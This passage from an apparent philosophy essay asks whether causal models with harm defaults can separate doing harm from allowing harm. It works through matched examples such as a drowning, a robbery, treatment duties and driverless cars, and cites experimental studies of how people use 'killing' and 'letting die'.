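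The first premise is close to a definition. A formula that gave a different answer because someone had named a variable "push" would be using the interpretation as well as the model. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) accept a similar conclusion about causation, writing that any definition of actual causation in these models has to involve more than the equations. The second premise needs an example.

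### A matched pair

Ann and Ben have so far appeared in one story, in which she pushes Carl into the river and he fails to pull him out. To get a strict pair, we can give each of them a separate story. In Ann's, she and Carl are alone beside a deep river and she pushes him in. In Ben's, Carl has fallen in by accident, and Ben is alone on the bank with a rope. Let D = 1 if Carl dies. Let A = 1 if Ann pushes him in her story, and if Ben withholds the rope in his. Both stories then have the equation

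D = A

with A = 1 and D = 1. Every definition that uses only this information treats Ann and Ben alike.

| Calculation | Ann pushes | Ben withholds the rope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| But-for test | Cause | Cause |
| Actual causation | Cause | Cause |
| Harm compared with A = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm compared with A = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions H1 and H2, with being alive as the default utility | Harm | Harm |
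| Share of equally weighted options that lead to death | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The formula is the same for Ann and Ben, so an inaction baseline distinguishes them only if the modeller sets the default at A = 0 for Ann and A = 1 for Ben.

In these equations, 0 means "doing nothing" only if someone says that it does. If we let R = 1 when Ben throws the rope, his equation becomes D = 1 − R, which looks different from Ann's, but only because we changed the coding. A formula that treated 0 as inaction would be relying on the notation to supply the default. *Graded Causation and Defaults* uses the same kind of recoding to give two different stories the same equations. In one, lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. In the other, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the man survives. If 1 means that the assassin does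 *not* add poison, survival depends on the assassin and the bodyguard exactly as the fire depends on the lightning and the match. Most people would call the match a cause of the fire, but few would call the antidote a cause of the man's survival.

### A robbery, a mercy killing and a car

Richens and colleagues discuss a matched pair of their own. In the first story, Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, notices that a more effective thief, Eve, is also following him. Alice steals $1, which puts Bob on his guard and stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second story, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, so she shoots Bob, giving him a painless death.

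Let E = 1 if Eve is there, A = 1 if Alice acts, V = 1 if Eve carries out her plan, and Y be how well things turn out for Bob, from 0 to 2. If we leave out a variable for whether Alice succeeds, since she always does, both stories have the equations

A = E
V = E × (1 − A)
Y = A + 2 × (1 − A) × (1 − V)

Alice acts, so V = 0 and Y = 1. If she had done nothing, V would have been 1 and Y would have been 0. The overall harm to Bob is therefore max{0, 0 − 1} = 0. But if we hold V at 0 and remove only her act, Y = 2, so the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1.

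Richens and colleagues think that Alice harms Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him, so they use the direct harm for the robbery and the overall harm for the shooting. They justify this by pointing out that Alice fired because of the effect on Eve's plans. Her reason for firing is reasonable to consider, but the equations leave it out. In both stories A = E, so Alice acts because Eve is there, whether she wants to take Bob's money or spare him pain.

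The moral difference between these two stories concerns whether Alice harms Bob, not whether she does or allows harm. She shoots him in one story and takes his money in the other, and nobody would say that shooting him was merely letting him die. People can disagree only about whether a quick death harms a man who would otherwise have died slowly. The pair therefore isn't an example of the second premise, but it shows that the same difficulty affects other moral distinctions.

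The case of the self-driving car that steers into a safety fence also has the same equations. Beckers and colleagues include a variable for whether the car hits the fence, but it always takes the same value as the decision to steer, so we can leave it out.

| | Robbery | Mercy killing | Self-driving car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E = 1 | Eve is following Bob | Eve is holding Bob | A stationary vehicle is ahead |
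| A = 1 | Alice steals $1 | Alice shoots Bob | The car steers into the fence |
| V = 1 | Eve steals $2 | Eve tortures Bob to death | The car hits the vehicle |
| Y = 2 | Bob keeps $2 | Bob lives | Bob is unhurt |
| Y = 1 | Bob has $1 left | Bob dies quickly | The fence injures Bob |
| Y = 0 | Bob has nothing left | Bob dies slowly | The collision injures Bob more severely |

If we set the default utility at Y = 2, all three cases count as harm, but not strict harm, under the definition of Beckers and colleagues. They count as harm because holding V at 0 and setting A to 0 gives Y = 2. The harm isn't strict because setting A to 0 with nothing held fixed gives Y = 0, which is worse than what happened.

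Beckers and colleagues add a third option, A = 2, in which the car alerts Bob, its driver, who believes that he could then have swerved to safety. If Bob is right, A = 2 leads to Y = 2 and the harm becomes strict, even though steering and doing nothing have the same outcomes as before. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, the extra option doesn't change the harm as long as the default is to do nothing. If the modeller makes alerting Bob the default, the harm rises from 0 to 1 on this scale.

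Adding options to the models can also distinguish the thief from the shooter. The thief could presumably have warned Bob that Eve was behind him, which would have saved all his money, so the harm she does becomes strict. The harm the shooter does doesn't, because she could do nothing to save Bob. This seems a more natural explanation of the difference than a choice between causal paths, but it fails if the thief has no way of warning Bob. The models then match again, although she is still robbing him.

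It isn't always clear which options belong in the model. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, Veronica saves Betty from drowning by pulling her out of a river, but accidentally breaks her arm in doing so. If the only alternative is to leave Betty in the river, the rescue does no harm. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, the verdict depends on whether the default utility is set at being safe and unhurt or at drowning. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people might disagree about whether a gentler rescue was possible. The car raises a similar question, because the manufacturer had restricted it to two options in such situations. An engineer could have given it a third, but that may not mean the car itself had that option.

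Some choices of options are plainly mistakes. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of soldiers who obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict. A sergeant and a major both order them to march. If the model allows each officer only to order a march or give no order, their orders can never conflict, and the model can't represent that the major's order would prevail. Adding a third option, giving a different order, corrects this. So there are standards for choosing options, but they concern whether the model describes the effects of interventions correctly, and the models of Ann and Ben already do that.

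### Adding variables until the models differ

One natural objection to the matched pair is that the equation D = A omits nearly everything about a drowning. Pushing someone into the water and withholding a rope are different events, so a more detailed model should represent the difference.

This reply has worked for another pair of cases. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattered bottle can't distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together. Halpern and Hitchcock add variables for whose rock hits, and the two cases then have different models. They compare this with a court case about two gunmen, in which the side on which the bullet entered the victim shows who killed him. They say that anyone arguing that one of two possible causes was the actual one needs a model with a variable whose value depends on which it was. A defender of a causal account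 of doing and allowing needs a similar variable for Ann and Ben.

The obvious candidate is whether Carl was already in danger. He was safe until Ann pushed him, but he was already in the water when Ben picked up the rope. Suppose we add to Ben's model that Carl is already in the water and that no rope reaches him. We can then add to Ann's model that the river is deep and that Carl falls in. The depth matters because her push would have been harmless if the river had been shallow.

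| | Ann's story | Ben's story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N = 1 | The river is deep | Carl is in deep water |
| A = 1 | Ann pushes Carl | Ben withholds the rope |
| W = 1 | Carl falls in | No rope reaches Carl |
| D = 1 | Carl dies | Carl dies |

Both models have the equations W = A and D = N × W, and all four variables have the value 1. In both, N was settled before the agent acted. Distinguishing them requires saying that being in deep water is a danger to Carl, while the depth of the river is only a background condition. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what N stands for rather than about the equations.

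Physical force looks more promising, since Ann's push exerts force on Carl and Ben exerts none. Let T = 1 if force passes from the agent to Carl. In Ann's story,

T = A
D = N × T

If Ben throws the rope and pulls Carl out, force passes from Ben to Carl, so in his story

T = 1 − A
D = N × (1 − T)

These equations look different, but the two models match if we pair T = 1 in Ann's model with T = 0 in Ben's. Carl dies from the presence of a force in one model and from the absence of a force in the other, and the equations don't specify which value represents the presence. Adding the variable helps only if the modeller also labels its values.

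Giving the agents more options can also distinguish Ann from Ben, as Bennett's count of movements did. But it can't distinguish Henry, who keeps still while dust settles on an electric circuit, from the man who keeps still while sitting on someone's chest. Most people say that Henry allows a death and the other man kills, yet their models match, and the agent's variable stands for the same thing in both. Adding variables for the dust or for the pressure on the victim's chest would lengthen the causal chains, but a modeller could give both chains the same number of links.

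Halpern and Hitchcock think that extra variables are unlikely to change which events count as causes unless they add a new path to the graph. In the bottle case they do add one, because Suzy's throw affects the bottle both by shattering it and by leaving nothing for Billy's rock to hit. In the two drownings, the extra variables mostly lie along an existing path. Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest that a model has enough variables for a causal claim if adding more no longer changes the verdict. By that standard, the simplest model of the drownings has enough variables, since none of these additions changes its verdict that both agents cause Carl's death.

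These pairs don't show that one can always rebuild a match between the equations. Complete physical descriptions of Ann's push and Ben's withholding the rope would differ, as they would for any two events. But a definition also needs a general rule about which physical differences matter. The most promising rule so far is that the agent's conduct must help to produce the harm, but guns pose a problem for it, because pulling a trigger can have the same structure as kicking away a rock.

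### Adding a normality ordering

The labels on the values seem to matter, so one could add them to the model. Ned Hall argued in 2007 that a theory of causation must distinguish a system's default states from deviations from them. He compared a neighbourhood patrol that stops a burglary with one that would have stopped a burglary if anyone had attempted it. Only the first causes a family to sleep peacefully through the night, but Hall thought that an analysis based on equations alone would count both as causes.

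*Graded Causation and Defaults* develops this idea with a normality ordering. Write s ⪰ s′ if situation s is at least as normal as s′, s ≻ s′ if s is strictly more normal, and s ≡ s′ if the two are equally normal. Some situations may not be comparable. The paper then adds a requirement to the definition of actual causation. To show that an effect depends on its cause, one imagines a situation in which the cause is different and the effect doesn't occur, perhaps with other variables held fixed. This situation must be at least as normal as the actual one.

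The requirement solves the problem about the antidote. To show that the man's survival depends on the antidote, one has to imagine that the assassin adds poison and the bodyguard adds nothing. Poisoning coffee and adding antidote to it are both atypical. The actual situation contains only the antidote and the imagined one contains only the poison, so the two situations aren't comparable, and the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

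The same method can rank the possible situations in the original story of Ann and Ben, where D = P × (1 − R), P = 1 if Ann pushes and R = 1 if Ben throws the rope. This equation has the same form as the one for the unwatered flowers, so Halpern and Hitchcock's rankings for the four views of omissions apply here too. Each triple in the table gives the values of P, R and D, so (1, 0, 1) represents what actually happened.

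| View of omissions | Ranking | Ann's push | Ben's failure to throw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | Cause | Not a cause |
| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Better cause | Weaker cause |
| Full causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Cause | Equally good cause |
| Causes if the agent was supposed to act (McGrath) | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) only if Ben was supposed to throw the rope | Cause | Depends on what Ben was supposed to do |

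A cause is "better" than another if its imagined situation is more normal. If Ann doesn't push, Carl lives without anyone doing anything unusual, but Ben can save him only by acting. The ranking for full causes is an extreme version of this view, since someone who holds the view could also accept a small difference between the two imagined situations.

The ranking on which omissions are never causes gives the result that a defender of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing wants. But we can ask, as we did with extra variables, whether a matched pair can be rebuilt when rankings are added. The answer depends on what "normal" means. Halpern and Hitchcock allow several meanings, including what usually happens, what morality or the law requires, and how a machine or an organ is supposed to work.

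Suppose the ranking reflects what usually happens. In the separate stories, where D = A, pushing people into rivers is rare. If nearly everyone on Ben's river who has a rope throws it to a drowning person, withholding a rope can be just as rare. The two models then have the same equation and the same ranking, but Ben still only lets Carl drown.

If "normal" means what people ought to do, the rankings match again when Ben is a lifeguard, because his failure to throw the rope breaches a duty, as Ann's push does. Most people would condemn him but would still say that he let Carl drown. A ranking by duty helps to show who acted wrongly, which is different from showing who did harm.

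Ranking inaction above action works better, because neither a local custom nor a job as a lifeguard changes it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* also mentions a related idea, that the default is how a system develops if nothing disturbs it. Left undisturbed, Carl stays dry in Ann's story and drowns in Ben's. But these rankings can't distinguish Henry from the man on someone's chest. Both keep still, and if nothing disturbs them, the dust settles and the man goes on sitting. For either of them, moving would therefore be less normal than what happened, so neither man's stillness counts as a cause, although the man on the chest seems to kill. Halpern and Hitchcock also point out that it isn't always clear what counts as an omission. If the hero of an action film survives poison gas by holding her breath, she could be described as doing something or as merely not breathing.

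Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, objects to normality orderings more generally. He argues that they produce unclear results, face counterexamples, and predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's causal judgments are firm. The last objection is troubling if we want to use the orderings for doing and allowing. When two people disagree about the flowers, it is useful to trace this to different rankings. But nearly everyone agrees that Ann killed Carl, and a framework that can fit any view by adjusting the ranking doesn't explain why. Halpern and Hitchcock can reply that people may defend and criticise rankings on rational grounds, as lawyers do in court. The reasons that decide between rankings would then explain the agreement. Nappo concludes that causal models are useful for representing causal structure but can't by themselves give a complete theory of what causes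 what in particular cases.

### Restricting which models are apt

In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald wants to solve the problem of isomorphic models without defaults. One reason is that there are many kinds of norm, and a complete theory would have to say which count and what to do when they conflict. Another is that if social rules, such as those about who may take pens from an office, help to determine causes, then causation is no longer independent of human minds. McDonald also cites Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer's argument that adding norms to the theory makes it psychologically implausible.

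Blanchard and Schaffer proposed instead that a model must include the "essential structure" of a situation, so a model may not be apt even if everything in it is true. McDonald thinks this is right but too vague, and offers a more exact requirement called Evident Mediation. Suppose Z depends on X and we add a variable N between them. If N replaces X in the equation for Z, N *fully* mediates, and we may leave it out. If X and N both appear in the equation for Z, N only *partially* mediates, and a model without it isn't apt.

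The antidote shows how this works. Let X = 1 if the assassin adds no poison, Y = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and Z = 1 if the man survives. The simple model has the equation Z = max(X, Y), like the model of the forest fire. Now let N = 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison:

N = min(1 − X, Y)
Z = max(X, N)

X appears in both equations, so N partially mediates between X and Z, and the model has to include N. Once N is included, the antidote can affect the man's survival only by neutralising poison. There is no poison, so removing the antidote makes no difference. Adding poison would make the antidote matter, but it would also change N from its actual value, which the definition of causation McDonald uses forbids. The antidote is therefore not a cause of the man's survival, and the model gives this result without any information about what is normal. The requirement to include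 partial mediators also explains why a model of Suzy and Billy has to include whether Billy's rock hits the bottle.

McDonald's requirement doesn't separate Ann from Ben. Carl's fall into the river comes between Ann's push and his death. If we hold fixed that he falls in, whether she pushed him makes no further difference, so the fall fully mediates and we may leave it out. The fact that no rope reaches Carl also fully mediates between Ben's withholding the rope and Carl's death. Both stories can therefore keep the equation D = A. The requirement isn't meant to settle problems about omissions, so this isn't a failure by McDonald's own standards. Blanchard and Schaffer use a separate principle for those problems.

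McDonald admits that a modeler may not notice when a model lacks a partially mediating variable. In practice, the modeler looks for an obvious omission and checks whether the model's results match their intuitions about causes. If they don't, someone who trusts the intuitions can claim that a variable must be missing, but McDonald thinks it is then up to them to identify it. Similarly, it seems fair to expect anyone who believes that a fuller causal model would reveal the distinction between doing and allowing harm to name the variable that reveals it.

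### What the argument leaves open

The argument proves that no formula, however complicated, can classify every case of doing and allowing correctly if its only inputs are the equations, the possible values and the actual values. The distinction may still depend on causation, because a model can leave out causal facts. For example, the simplest model of Suzy and Billy can't show whose rock arrived first.

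A modeller can also add information to a bare model by labelling one value of each variable as inactive, giving weights to the agent's options, specifying which process threatens the victim, or recording what belongs to whom. Two models with the same equations can differ in any of these ways, so the argument doesn't apply to a definition that uses such additions. The argument also doesn't show that the additions must be moral. For example, a modeller can record whether Ben moved his arm without deciding whether he should have thrown the rope. But each addition supplies information that can't be derived from the equations, and the independence test then applies to how the modeller obtained it.

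## Where the default comes from, and the charge of circularity

Definitions of harm can distinguish cases that share the same equations because they use a default, which someone supplies along with the model. If people choose the default by first deciding who behaved badly, the calculation only restates that decision as a number. This is the charge of circularity, and it matters most where only the default separates an agent who does harm from one who allows it.

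### The passer-by and the doctor

Suppose a patient has the disease that kills half of those who go untreated, and someone who could give him Treatment 1 doesn't treat him. If that person is a passer-by with no duty of care, Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default, so the harm is 0. If the person is a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1, they use Treatment 1 as the default. It would save 60% of those who would otherwise die, so the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The last row of the table adds a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 2, which saves every patient who isn't allergic to it.

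| Who leaves the patient untreated | Default | Expected harm | Harm once the patient has died |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passer-by | No treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor, guidelines require Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Doctor, guidelines require Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 |

In every row the equations are the same, the agent does the same thing, and the patient has the same even chance of survival. The duty of care accounts for the whole difference between 0 and 0.3. The rise from 0.3 to 0.4 is odder, since equally many patients recover under either treatment. But Treatment 2 kills some who would have recovered without it, so withholding it harms more people and also benefits a few. By this measure, a doctor who negligently withholds treatment does more harm at a hospital that has chosen the more dangerous drug.

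The defaults for the golf clubs and the tip also depend on what people owe or expect. Richens and colleagues say that calling Alice's conduct harmless when she keeps her clubs relies on the judgment that she has no ethical obligation to give them to Bob, whereas a shop clerk would have one if Bob had already paid. Beckers and colleagues give similar reasons for their default utilities. Nothing in their story entitles Robin to expect golf clubs, whereas an American waiter almost always gets a tip and depends on tips for much of his income.

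### The case for a flexible default

Both teams think the freedom to choose a default is a strength. Richens and colleagues compare the question "Was this harmful?" with "Was this treatment effective?", which might mean more effective than nothing or than a rival drug. The context usually shows which comparison the speaker means. They therefore call the ability to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault".

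Beckers and colleagues give an example in which the two sides disagree only about the default. A hospital uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. His family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so one should compare the death only with outcomes that were possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues say that anyone who claims that harm occurred has to justify the default they used.

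That is useful to a court because it identifies what the two sides should argue about. But as with Ann and Ben, the formula puts almost no limit on the verdict until something restricts the choice of default. The hospital can choose what it actually did as the default, which makes its harm zero. The family can make the harm positive by choosing any alternative under which the patient would have lived.

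### Four sources of defaults

The reasons the two teams give for their defaults suggest four possible rules for restricting the choice of default. The default might always be physical inactivity, or it might be what people usually do in the circumstances, what duty requires of them, or whatever would give the victim what he is entitled to. The table applies each rule to the passer-by, the doctor bound to give Treatment 1, a parent who lets a child starve, and someone who kills an attacker in self-defence. Being alive is worth 1 and being dead 0.

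| Source of the default | Passer-by | Doctor on duty | Parent | Self-defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inactivity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What usually happens | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| What duty requires | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| What the victim is entitled to | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Ordinary description | Allows harm | Allows harm | Disputed | Does harm |

Using physical inactivity as the default comes closest to matching the ordinary descriptions. The only doubtful case is the parent who starves a baby. Colombo (2024), in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, calls this an obvious case of allowing harm, but notes that people often describe it as harming the baby. The rule also requires no moral judgment. Its difficulties are with muscular spasms and moving cars, where it is unclear what inactivity would be or why it should matter.

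The second row assumes that passers-by usually leave treatment to others and that people under attack rarely kill. Both are facts one could check by counting. But a default based on what usually happens protects bad customs as well as good ones. Suppose every shopkeeper in a street pays a gang for protection, until one refuses. The gang is worse off than if he had paid as usual, so by this rule he harms it, just as the diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter.

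A duty-based default would rule out the gang's complaint, but it makes two other mistakes. First, it treats the doctor's and the parent's failures to help like poisonings. Second, it can count killings that duty permits or requires as harmless. Duty permits killing in self-defence without requiring it, so there is no single default. If we use a person's actual conduct as the default whenever he stays within his duties, as Richens and colleagues do with the passer-by, the harm is 0. If a police officer has a duty to shoot a gunman to save hostages, the default is the shot, so the harm is again 0, even though the officer killed a man. Defenders of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing would say that the officer did harm but had an excellent justification for it.

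Shelly Kagan once suggested that people classify conduct in roughly this way, calling it doing harm when it breaches a norm and allowing harm when it doesn't, though he worried that the suggestion was too crude. Colombo (2018), in *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, answers with a case in which a bee sting sends Bob into anaphylactic shock. A doctor standing nearby has the adrenaline that would save him but doesn't inject it. She breaks one of the strictest rules of her profession, but the sting caused the shock, and Colombo thinks it untenable to say that the doctor did the harm.

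Entitlements look more promising, because Foot and Quinn also appeal to rights. Killing the attacker then counts as harm unless he has lost his right not to be killed or the defender's right outweighs it, and both conditions are reasonable to argue about. However, the doctor's patient is entitled to treatment, so the harm is 0.3. To classify the doctor as merely allowing harm, we would have to count only the patient's rights against interference and not his rights to help. But separating interference from a failure to help already requires the distinction the default was meant to provide. Colombo complains that such accounts merely relabel a difference between rights that we already thought important. They can also misclassify cases. Someone who stops a lifeguard on her way to a drowning swimmer affects only the swimmer's right to be rescued, but he seems to do harm rather than merely allow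 it.

Quinn can avoid the circularity because he doesn't rely on rights alone to sort the cases. He can sort them by action and inaction, and use rights to explain why that distinction matters. A modeller could do the same by taking the default from physical inactivity and leaving rights out of the formula.

### Circular inputs and non-causal inputs

A default can depend on moral or social facts without being circular. One test is whether two people who disagree about the verdict could still agree about the default. If Bob paid for the golf clubs, his receipt shows it. Someone who insists that the negligent doctor only let his patient die can still accept that the hospital's printed guidelines required Treatment 1. These inputs are non-causal, because no equation in the model contains them, but we can find them without knowing the verdict.

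Other defaults do worse on this check. For the patient with the allergic reaction, Richens and colleagues took no treatment as the default, although his doctor had followed the guidelines. Someone who thought this doctor had harmed nobody could insist that the guidelines set the default here too, as they did for the negligent doctor. Anyone who rejected the verdict that the doctor harmed his patient would reject the default for the same reason.

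A default based on duty can be easy to establish and still make the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing trivial. Suppose the default is always what duty required. To do harm is then to leave someone worse off than if one had done one's duty, and the doctrine becomes the claim that failing in one's duty is harder to justify than not failing in it. That claim is true whatever our duties are. Rachels could accept it and still hold that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, because he would add that we have equally strong duties to avoid both.

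The same default is suitable for other purposes. Richens and colleagues find it natural to compare the outcome of a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy. A court working out damages has already decided that the doctor owed the patient treatment. It wants to know how much the patient lost by not getting it, and 0.6 is a sensible answer.

Zhao (2026), in *Killing and letting die: consequence responsibility in guidance control*, uses professional roles openly in this way. To find out who is responsible for a death, Zhao removes each person's contribution in turn, holds standing roles and protocols fixed, and asks whether the death still depends on that contribution. The procedure treats acts and omissions alike, and Zhao concludes that where a killing and a letting die meet the same conditions for responsibility, no moral difference between them remains. A defender of the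 doctrine won't find this persuasive, because the procedure removes an omission by putting an act in its place, which gives up the inaction baseline from the start. The procedure is still reasonable for a hospital inquiry, where the people involved held definite roles.

### Colombo's self-contained networks

Colombo accepts that norms help to set the default and presents this as an advantage. Her account builds on a definition by Christopher Hitchcock, who also worked with Halpern on normality orderings. Each variable has a default value, which is normal or needs no explanation, and its other values are deviant. The network between a cause and an effect consists of the variables on the paths that connect them. It is *self-contained* if every variable affected by others in the network takes its default value whenever those others do, with everything outside the network held at its actual value.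 Roughly, a self-contained network contains the whole explanation of why something abnormal happened. Colombo proposes that when a harm depends on an agent's conduct, the agent does the harm if the network connecting them is self-contained and allows it otherwise.

For example, suppose that in Carl's drowning, where D = P × (1 − R), the defaults are that Ann doesn't push, Ben doesn't throw the rope and Carl lives.

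- For Ann, set P to its default of 0 and leave R at 0. Then D = 0 × 1 = 0, which is the default. The network is self-contained, so she does harm.
- For Ben, R is already at its default of 0, and P stays at 1. Then D = 1 × 1 = 1, which is deviant. The network isn't self-contained, because we have to mention Ann to explain the death, so he allows harm.

So far the account requires no moral input. Hitchcock suggests that states requiring voluntary movement are usually deviant, and those compatible with keeping still are usually defaults. That rule again relies on physical inactivity, and it also implies that a man who sits motionless on someone's chest merely allows her to suffocate.

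Colombo uses norms to separate the omissions that matter from those that don't. If a neighbour promises to water your flowers and forgets, he allows them to die. The Queen of England didn't water them either, but she had nothing to do with their death. Colombo counts an omission as allowing only if it is deviant, as the neighbour's is, and otherwise treats it as a background condition. But if watering is the neighbour's default and the flowers normally live, his network is self-contained, which implies that he kills them. To avoid this, Colombo sets the flowers' default to dying when she assesses the neighbour, since flowers die if nobody waters them. When she assesses the Queen, she sets it to living. Colombo admits that this solution isn't elegant.

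It also leaves much to the modeller. With Carl already in the water, D = 1 − R, and there are four ways to assign defaults to Ben's conduct and Carl's fate.

| Normal for Ben | Normal for Carl | Carl's fate if Ben does what is normal | Result for Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not throwing | Living | Dies (deviant) | Allows harm |
| Throwing | Living | Lives (default) | Does harm |
| Throwing | Dying | Lives (deviant) | Allows harm |
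| Not throwing | Dying | Dies (default) | Does harm |

Colombo uses the first assignment for an ordinary failure to rescue and the third for the neighbour. Under the first, however, her further rule makes Ben's failure a background condition, like the Queen's, because his failure isn't deviant. The fourth assignment counts a bystander who does nothing unusual as doing harm. It is hard to dismiss, since Colombo herself says that once someone is drowning, death is more likely to be the expected course of events.

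The second and third assignments explain why people disagree about the starving child. Both treat feeding the child as the default for a parent. If the child's living is also a default, a parent who doesn't feed him kills him. If instead a child naturally dies when nobody feeds him, the parent only lets him die. The same choice arises for Bob and the bee sting. Colombo is sure that the doctor with the adrenaline allows Bob's death, and that verdict requires the third assignment. Her account gives no reason to treat Bob's dying as normal and the child's as abnormal, except that doing so gives the verdicts people find natural. The input is then circular in the plain sense, since we find the default by looking at the verdict.

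She anticipates the complaint that the model just puts our understanding of doing and allowing into the values of the variables, and she is willing to concede it. She replies that the model shows which expectations a person's classification depends on, and therefore why people disagree. On her view, "doing" and "allowing" are labels for a moral heuristic, a shortcut that saves people from working through every consideration. In ordinary cases, the labels track whether the agent meant harm, how likely and severe the harm was, and whether the agent broke a norm. They can mislead people when a case is unfamiliar or its description leaves out too much.

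Circularity is less of a problem for Colombo's account than for one that aims to justify the doctrine, because a heuristic may contain moral information. But the distinction then has no weight of its own. If we already know that a doctor broke her duty and wanted her patient to die, learning that she "did harm" in Colombo's sense tells us little more, and counting it against her would count the same facts twice. Woollard and Quinn want the distinction to supply a reason that remains after we have accounted for motives and broken rules.

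Driverless cars, the subject of Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem*, are an unfamiliar case of this kind. A car hits a pedestrian if its software doesn't brake, so H = 1 − B. With his being unhurt as the default, the network is self-contained if people expect a car to brake for pedestrians, and the software does harm by driving on. If they expect it to hold its course until someone intervenes, the network isn't self-contained and the software allows harm. The convention for human drivers is old and well known, but manufacturers and regulators are still forming the one for software, and a manufacturer could improve its position by getting the public used to cars that don't brake. Blair's objection to Woollard's normal presuppositions, that expectations can change without changing who does harm, applies here too, because the pedestrian has as much reason to complain whichever the public expects.

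### Experiments on how people use the words

Two experiments suggest that Colombo is at least partly right about ordinary usage. In *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found that people are more likely to describe conduct as doing, rather than allowing, if they think it morally bad. The doctrine needs the opposite order, and philosophers usually start from the classification and argue that it affects how bad the conduct is.

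Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020), in *How do people use 'killing', 'letting die' and related bioethical concepts?*, looked for the same effect in medicine. They asked 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople to describe what physicians did in end-of-life scenarios, which differed in whether the patient had consented and whether the physician acted or omitted to act. Participants tended to say that the physician ended the patient's life if the patient wanted to live, but allowed it to end if the patient wanted to die. Whether the physician acted or omitted to act had a weaker effect than consent, and only on the laypeople, while those with medical training relied on consent alone.

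That is awkward for any definition that has to pass both the sorting test and the independence test. If medical professionals classify the cases correctly, a formula needs the patient's wishes as an input, and a formula based on movement or causal structure will misclassify some cases. A philosopher could reply that "ended the patient's life" sounds like an accusation, so people avoid saying it about a physician they approve of, whatever they think he did. This is plausible, but it means that people's labels are poor evidence about the distinction, and philosophers' own labels may be no better.

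Relying on judgments about causation instead doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *Moral Evaluations of Organ Transplantation Influence Judgments of Death and Causation*, Nair-Collins and Gerend (2015) ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to read a morally good or morally bad version of a story about surgeons removing organs from an unconscious donor. Those who read the good version were more likely to believe that the donor was already dead and that removing the organs didn't cause his death. People's attitudes to euthanasia and organ donation also predicted their answers, whichever version they read.

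Other evidence suggests that causal judgments also shape moral ones. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgment mainly by affecting what people regard as the cause. Both effects could operate in the same person. *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, a behavioural study by Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, found that the agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. The label therefore depended on the order of effects rather than on people's disapproval. But the study doesn't support the doctrine either, since it suggests that people don't decide whether an act is wrong by first deciding whether it is a killing.

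Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, tested more directly how much moral weight people give the distinction. People rated policies that would knowingly damage a resource to prevent greater damage, or would let the greater damage happen. When they saw one policy at a time, their approval of doing the damage depended on their thinking style and on how strongly they endorsed moral rules against harm. When they saw both together, their ratings were influenced by the total damage but not by whether it was done or allowed. Someone who regards the doctrine as a bias will consider the ratings made side by side more reflective. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that they think doing harm is worse because it violates rights, which a resource doesn't have.

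### Evidence for a third category

People may also give inconsistent answers because experimenters offer them only two options. Barry and colleagues used four stories about a cart that injures Tom at the bottom of a hill. In the first, John pushes the cart, which philosophers agree is doing harm. In the second, he doesn't put a rock in its way, which they agree is allowing harm. In the other two, he either removes a rock that would have stopped the cart or puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way. Their first two studies support classifying the last two cases as enabling harm, which is neither doing nor allowing.

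In their third study, people judged how much responsibility John had to compensate Tom. They treated enabling more like doing harm when John was to blame, and more like allowing harm when he was innocent. A modeller deciding how seriously to take the removal of a barrier would therefore get different answers depending on John's guilt, even though the cart rolls in the same way.

Two theories give "enable" a causal meaning that "allow" seems to lack, but neither lets a structural causal model distinguish doing from allowing by its equations alone. Barry and colleagues describe one by Steven Sloman and others, on which "A enables B" implies that B depends on A, that A is necessary for B, and that B has other causes. By that standard Ann enables Carl's death, since her push was necessary and Ben's failure was another cause. Phillip Wolff's theory is about forces. A cause pushes something towards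 a result that it had no tendency to reach, while an enabler helps it towards a result that it was already tending to reach. Wolff showed people animations of electric fans blowing a boat across a pool, and they chose the words that the theory predicted. A tendency is a default that doesn't depend on morality, but it is a fact about forces that a modeller has to add to the equations, and Ben exerts no force on anything.

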